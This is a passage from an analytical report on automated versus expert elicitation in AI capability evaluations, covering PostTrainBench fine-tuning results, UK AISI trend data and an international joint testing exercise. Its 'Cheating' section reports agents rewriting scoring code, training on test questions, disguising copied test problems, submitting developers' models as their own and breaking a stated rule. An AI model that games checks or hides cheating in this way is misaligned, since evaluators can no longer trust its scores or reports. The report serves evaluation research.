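Designing tests seems to be even harder for agents. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that resembles grading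 open-ended answers.

The evidence so far favours letting agents search for improvements after people have chosen the tasks and checked the scoring, and having people investigate surprising results. TasteVal's design could test this directly. Either a specialist or an agent would decide what to try to raise another model's score, and the same Coder would make the changes in both cases. The difference between the two final scores would be the automated-expert gap, with the effect of programming skill largely removed. PostTrainBench, in which agents retrain small language models, has a similar design, but its scores still depend on programming skill.

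## AI research: agents and expert teams training the same models

PostTrainBench has agents retrain small language models that the models' developers have also trained, so each model has a score for an agent's work and one for an expert team's on the same tests. This comparison comes closer to measuring the gap between automated and expert elicitation than a human baseline does, although the agents and developers had very unequal resources and different goals.

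### Why fine-tuning counts as elicitation

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, unlike a better prompt or harness, but it still counts as elicitation when it brings out something the model could already do. For example, a base model, which is trained only to continue text, may answer a question correctly but in a format that the scorer cannot read. Training it on suitable examples can fix the format without teaching it new facts.

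This effect can be large on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The base models in PostTrainBench scored 8.5%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score that low, so much of the problem must be the format of the models' answers.

Fine-tuning can bring out skills a model already has or teach it new ones, and a higher score alone does not show which happened. One check is few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt without fine-tuning the model. If that raises the score as much as fine-tuning does, the model probably already had the skill.

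Evaluators care about fine-tuning because anyone with a model's weights can do it. It takes a lot of skilled work, since someone has to find training data, write the code and work out why a trained model still fails. To fully automate elicitation, evaluators need agents that can do all of this.

### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether AI agents can train a base model without human help. The agent receives the model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, but no starter code or training data. The test pairs four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (two from the Qwen3 family, plus SmolLM3 and Gemma 3) with seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations.

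In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma 3 to write short Python functions. Before training, the model solved none of the 20 test problems it tried. The agent found a public set of coding examples, removed those that resembled the test, and started training on about 203,000 of them. The job timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and repaired a missing configuration file, and the model scored 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, 9 hours and 20 minutes into the run. An experienced engineer would probably have timed a short trial first and saved most of the six hours spent on the failed job.

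The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 / (*S*(developer) − *S*(base))

where *S*(developer) is the average score of the developers' own trained versions and *S*(base) that of the untrained models. Closing the whole distance on any one benchmark therefore adds the same amount, about 6.2 points, to the total. The best agent in March was Claude Opus 4.6, working in Claude Code.

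| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, few-shot | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
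| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

If the developers' versions represent expert elicitation, the gap between automated and expert elicitation was about 28 points. Opus 4.6 covered 36% of the distance from the untrained models to the developers' versions.

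When function calling is excluded and the other six benchmarks are reweighted to make up the total, the models trained by Opus 4.6 average 18.9%, while the untrained models average 19.4% when given a few examples in the prompt. On average across these six benchmarks, ten hours of training by the best agent therefore brought out no more capability than a better prompt did. The comparison slightly favours few-shot prompting, which also dropped the fixed chat format that the main test imposes.

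### Function calling

In a function-calling test, the model reads a request and a description of a software tool, then must write a command with exactly the right values. The skill is narrow, the format is strict, and a program can check each answer immediately. This is also the one benchmark where few-shot prompting hardly helped, so training had the most room to improve scores.

The best agent runs scored higher than the developers' own versions of the same models. On tool use, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version. Another run trained SmolLM3 to 91%, although its developer, Hugging Face, had trained its own version for tool use and reached 84%. Agents also beat Google's version of Gemma 3 on science questions, but only by 33% to 31%.

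Those are the best individual results. Across all four models and three repeats, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged only 30.8% on function calling, partly because Rank and colleagues penalised several of its runs for cheating. For elicitation, the best run without cheating matters more than the average.

Opus 4.6 covered only 9% of the distance on creative writing and 28% on medical conversations. In both tasks, another language model grades the answers and there is no fixed format to learn. But clear scoring is not enough by itself, because the agent covered only 12% of the distance on competition mathematics, which has exact answers. Small models cannot solve most of those problems, so training would have to teach them a lot of new mathematics.

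### How unequal the two sides were

Developers typically spend thousands of processor hours on post-training, at least a hundred times what each agent had. They also had teams of specialists and could revise their methods over many rounds. Some of the 28 points must come from these advantages.

Other differences favoured the agents. Each agent trained a model for a single benchmark, while the developers were building general assistants that also had to chat, write code and refuse dangerous requests. Google could probably have beaten 89% on function calling if that had been its only goal. The rules also barred agents from training on the test questions but let them read the questions and score their models on them during the run, which a proper gap study would not allow.

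These biases work in opposite directions and nobody has measured either, so the 28-point gap is not a reliable estimate of the difference in skill. A fairer test would give specialists one chip, ten hours and one benchmark. The main expense would be the specialists' time, since Rank and colleagues put the chip time for each combination at about $30 at most.

Many agents stopped before their time ran out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually stopped within two or three hours, and when Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often finished in under ten. Scores also depended on the harness: GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, which is barely above the score with no training. An evaluator who had tried only OpenCode would have concluded that this agent could not fine-tune. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, which charts the public leaderboard,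 lists the harness used for each entry.

### Cheating

Agents gamed the benchmark in several ways. In early trials, one rewrote the scoring code to inflate its results, and another downloaded the developer's finished model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues tightened the instructions and added a language-model agent to judge the code from each run. If the judge finds that a run used forbidden data or a forbidden model, the run receives the untrained model's score.

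The judge still found 23 cases of training on test data among the agents added later. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and, in one case, changed the function names, which hid their origin. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model, submitted the developer's version instead, and acknowledged this in its code comments. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted in one run that the rules barred it from generating data with OpenAI's models, but used them to generate data several hours later, probably after the rule had dropped out of its working memory.

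Opus 4.6 scored highest and was also flagged for cheating most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had no flags, so a good score did not depend on cheating.

The penalty stops agents from benefiting from cheating that is caught, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. Eight of Opus 4.6's flags were on the Python benchmark, where it had only 12 runs. If each flag was a separate run and those runs received about the average untrained score, the other four must have averaged roughly 48%, about twice the published 24.7%. The published score is therefore a poor measure of how well Opus 4.6 can train a model to program when it follows the rules. Any cheating that the judge missed would have raised the score instead.

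If cheating of this sort went undetected, the agent doing the elicitation could feed the answers to the tested model, and an evaluator would mistake memorised answers for a dangerous skill. The cheating in AISI's cyber tests is different because the tested model itself looks for a shortcut.

### Later agents

The conference version of *PostTrainBench*, presented at ICML 2026, reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent. In July the maintainers released version 1.1, which made cheating harder. On that version, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 33.8%, according to the comparison in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

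*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for newer agents on the original seven benchmarks, including a score of 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It also introduces a harness in which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 39.0%, up from 31.7% in Claude Code. The table shows how much of the gap to the developers' versions each agent closed.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer |
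|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 89% | 111% | 108% |
| Science questions | 61% | 78% | 84% |
| School arithmetic | 31% | 74% | 87% |
| Medical conversations | 28% | 53% | 63% |
| Python functions | 20% | 87% | 79% |
| Competition mathematics | 12% | 21% | 35% |
| Creative writing | 9% | 36% | 49% |
| Weighted average | 36% | 66% | 72% |

On function calling, agents now beat the developers on average, not just in their best runs. Without function calling, GPT-5.6 Sol averages 31.5%, well above the 19.4% that the untrained models reach with few-shot prompting. The gap to the developers' versions has shrunk from 28 points to 15, or to 12 with TrainExplorer.

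Version 1.2 of the official leaderboard reportedly lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.8%. That version uses a different set of benchmarks, so the score can't be compared directly with the 23.2% from March or the 51.1% for the developers' versions.

Rank and colleagues predicted that agents would reach around 30% fairly easily, mostly by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought higher scores would probably require reinforcement learning, new methods or distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Some newer agents use distillation. Gao and colleagues found it in 10 of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 28 runs, mostly on medical conversations and creative writing, and in none of GPT-5.5's. DeepSeek scored 36.4% in their tests and GPT-5.5 scored 27.8%. Distillation can add knowledge that the small model never had, so part of the recent progress comes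 from teaching models new things rather than eliciting what they could already do.

### What human guidance added

TrainExplorer's gain came from a harness that people designed. Its agents use a library of more than 300 research papers to list possible training methods, then change one part of the process at a time to see what helps. GLM-5.2 switched away from its first strategy 9.5% of the time in Claude Code, compared with 37.5% in the new harness. On the smallest base model, removing the planning stage lowered the score from 37.8% to 32.5%, and removing the one-change-at-a-time rule lowered it to 34.2%. A specialist would plan and test one change at a time without being asked, which suggests that some of what agents lacked was research judgement rather than coding skill.

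Other failures were much simpler. Gao and colleagues examined 100 training sessions by leading models in an ordinary harness. In 23, the agent mishandled the marker that tells a model to stop writing, so the trained model kept writing past its answer. In 22 it used too little data, and in 4 it never delivered a model. After the researchers wrote guidance on these mistakes, the counts in another 100 sessions fell to 14, 3 and 0. People had to spot each problem only once, since the agents could apply the guidance to every later model.

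### Fine-tuning in a capability evaluation

An evaluator usually wants to know about one specific skill, so the agents' narrow focus matters less than it would to a company building an assistant. If the skill has a quick, reliable score and public training data, an agent can already do much of the work of training the model. With a small model, the evaluator could afford several runs and keep the best. A frontier model would cost far more to train, and PostTrainBench tested only models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. Useful data may also be scarce for the skills that worry evaluators most, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment.

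A failed attempt by an agent is weak evidence that fine-tuning would not work. In March, an evaluator who relied only on the best agent would have got lower scores from the base models on school arithmetic than one who added a few examples to the prompt. Evaluators can try both with little effort.

Misusers may not need a frontier model to automate fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues trained an open model with 35 billion parameters on 324 recorded sessions of stronger models doing post-training. The open model's PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's in the same set-up. Evaluators who assume that only specialists will fine-tune an open model are therefore already too optimistic, at least for narrow skills that are easy to score.

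## One institute's tests in all three domains

Results in cyber security, biology and AI research are hard to compare when every study uses its own models, experts and scoring rules. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in all three areas, which removes some of these differences. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, December 2025) draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems, the newest released in October 2025. It does not name the models. Each model usually attempted each task ten times.

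### Results in December 2025

| Test | Human comparison | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | 1–3 years of professional experience | 50% success, up from under 9% in late 2023 |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | At least 10 years of experience | First successes |
| Biology questions | Experts scored 38% | About 61% |
| Chemistry questions | Experts scored 48% | Above the experts |
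| Biology troubleshooting questions | Experts scored 44% | About 83% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting questions | Experts scored 38% | Above the experts |
| Software tasks longer than an hour | Experts estimated the time needed | 42% success, up from under 5% in late 2023 |

For the human comparison in the cyber tests, each task is labelled with how much skill and experience a person would need. The biology and chemistry baselines are actual scores from people with PhDs or equivalent professional experience. They answered two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. AISI reports the models' results relative to these experts, so a model that does 60% better than an expert score of 38% scores about 61%.

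AISI also asked models to write full laboratory protocols in bacteriology, virology and chemistry. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory. Models could also find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid (a circular piece of DNA) without being told which ones to look for. They still had trouble joining the sequences in the right order, a problem that also held back many novices in the Active Site trial.

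Non-experts who used a model to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). How much the model raises the success rate depends on how often the internet-only group succeeded. If 10% of that group had succeeded, the odds ratio would imply 34% with a model, and if 30% had, it would imply 67%.

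In AISI's laboratory studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. This correlation may only mean that more motivated participants ask more questions. Active Site found no clear benefit from heavier use.

AISI's autonomy tests cover basic skills, simplified AI research and simplified self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers. On 11 self-replication tasks, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The 42% figure for software is less informative about AI research, because a well-defined programming job needs little research judgement.

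### Newer results

As of 25 November 2026, AISI had listed no second edition of its trends report among its posts, but several figures in the first edition are out of date, including the eight-month doubling time for the length of cyber tasks. The report's figure of 42% on hour-long software tasks also looks very outdated given METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the open model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

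AISI's biology work in October 2026 moved closer to AI research. One study tested whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the originals offers less protection. Another found that removing dangerous data before training an open protein model was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it. Evaluators who tested such a model only as released could therefore underestimate what someone could do by fine-tuning its weights.

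### What software does and what people do

| Test | Software | Specialists or participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks | Runs the agent and checks the answer | Write tasks, judge their difficulty, improve the harness |
| Biology and chemistry questions | Asks the questions and grades the answers | Write questions and grading guidance, set the baseline, check a sample of grades |
| Written protocols | Writes, criticises and grades the plans | Write the rubric, select papers, check some plans and test some in a laboratory |
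| Software tasks | Runs the agent and calculates success rates | Estimate how long each task would take a person |
| Studies with participants | Answers participants' questions | Do the task, supervise the work, judge the outcome |

Software does most of the repetitive work in every domain. Specialists contribute most in biology, where they have to specify what a good answer contains. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how AISI did this in 2024. Experts and staff usually revised each question and its grading guidance two or three times. For a much stronger or unfamiliar model, experts graded about 50 answers per question set to check the automated grader. In a set of 280 questions with ten attempts at each, that would be less than 2% of the 2,800 answers.

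Grading a full protocol is harder. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink's *Long-Form Tasks* gives the example of making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread through pollen. A language model compares the plan with an expert's ten-point rubric and stops at the first level whose requirements the plan doesn't meet. A score below five means the plan lacks something essential. The model grades each plan ten times, and AISI uses the median score.

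That repetition reduces random error but not a consistent bias. When experts checked a small sample of petunia plans that the grader had called feasible, they lowered the scores of more than 70%. The grader had accepted many plans that used a generic carrier for the new gene, although the rubric required a named one. The experts used the same rubric but read it more strictly. AISI could clarify the rubric's wording, but Pencharz and colleagues found that little of this work carries over to a new protocol. An automated biology test therefore needs new expert work for each subject, while a program can check a flag in the same way for any cyber task.

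Some specialist work is becoming automated. To find out what a model with safeguards can do, testers may have to get past its refusals. In two tests about six months apart, AISI's experts took ten minutes to find a widely effective way to do this for one model and more than seven hours for another. In February 2026, AISI introduced a technique that generates such attacks automatically, even against the best-defended systems.

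The International Network, also known as NAAIMES, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automation also steers evaluators towards testing skills a machine can easily score. The network recommends checking automated grades against human ones on a representative sample. Its guidance does not cover uplift studies and expert assessments, which provide much of the best evidence in biology.

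### Why these figures do not measure the gap

Most of the trends report compares a model with people, which doesn't measure how much better elicitation could add. In biology, the best model scored 61% and the experts scored 38%, a relative lead of 60%. If the experts had scored 50%, the lead would have shrunk to about 22%, but the model's own score would still be 61%.

The human baseline also depends on how hard people try. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when they paid a bonus for correct answers, some participants typed a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard and moved on. This makes a model look better by comparison, even though its elicitation hasn't changed.

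Given these scores, expert elicitation could add at most about 39 points on the biology questions and 17 on biology troubleshooting, but those limits are too high to be of much use.

AISI comes closest to measuring the gap in a cyber experiment. Its specialists spent two weeks improving one model's harness, changing the command-line tool, the instructions and the way it handled long tasks. Performance rose by nearly 10 percentage points with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens. The new harness also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

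The 10 points are what two more weeks of expert effort added over AISI's previous best harness. That harness was also expert work, so the 10 points don't measure the gap between automated and expert elicitation. No tuning agent tried to improve the same harness, and an agent might have found some of the same changes.

In a smaller comparison of this kind in biology, Pencharz and colleagues had models write the petunia protocol from memory, with web search, or with papers that experts had chosen. The chosen papers raised the estimated chance of success by 30% for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet but made no significant difference for o1-preview, which scored highest. The size of Claude's gain is uncertain because the grader was lenient.

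In late 2024, the best harnesses from outside developers raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% compared with a minimal harness. The difference has since narrowed, perhaps because the benchmark was nearly solved. The experiments in the three domains used different models and starting points, so they can't show which domain has the largest gap. AISI says it may be underestimating models in general, because it often cannot fine-tune them and does not always build a special harness.

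### When several institutes ran the same tests

Agent tests also depend on expert preparation when the scoring is automatic. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by nine members of the International Network. In one part, agents handled tasks involving fraud or private information in nine languages, and people and two language models judged whether the agents had acted safely. The automated judges disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

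The automated judges were usually more lenient than people. For example, when agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification, people counted this as a failure, but some automated judges passed it because the agent had not finished. People also disagreed with one another on borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing names. Graders need a rule for such cases to judge them consistently.

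In the cyber part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and InterCode-CTF. They all started with ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens for each, then each varied different settings. The results therefore show the effect of the settings more than differences between institutes.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode success rate with the ordinary prompt | 67.5% | 56.5% |
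| Failed Cybench runs that used up the token budget | 81% | 19% |
| Failed runs in which the agent gave up | under 10% | about 40% |
| Runs with near-identical consecutive reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed InterCode runs with signs of a technical fault | 13% | 40% |

The two models failed in different ways. Model E kept repeating itself until it ran out of tokens, and doubling its token budget barely helped. Model F tended to quit early. A specialist might give Model E a way to detect loops and tell Model F to keep trying, but a fixed pipeline would give both models the same setup.

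Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, also affected the models differently. In the detailed results, Model E got worse at high temperatures while Model F hardly changed, but the report's closing summary reverses the two. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few tasks for each model before the full test. A tuning agent could easily do this.

Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect overall. For example, agents without the tool for running Python ran it from the command line instead. This is weak evidence that expert elicitation adds little, because the two alternative prompts gave general advice about reasoning and did not address the models' specific failures. Palisade's redesign, which did address such failures, greatly raised GPT-4o's score on the same benchmark.

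Some of the failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one InterCode task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py". Four of Model F's ten attempts at the task failed as a result, though these were only about 0.5% of its 790 attempts overall. Internet access was probably a bigger problem. An automated scan found connection failures in almost all of the roughly 40 tasks that the models usually failed, but in very few of the others. Those tasks may have seemed difficult partly because the agents could not reach the files they needed.

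In one such task, both models failed all ten attempts. The researchers could open the missing file in an ordinary web browser, so they concluded that the test environment was probably at fault. An agent confined to that environment could not have checked this way, and might reasonably have treated the missing file as part of the puzzle.
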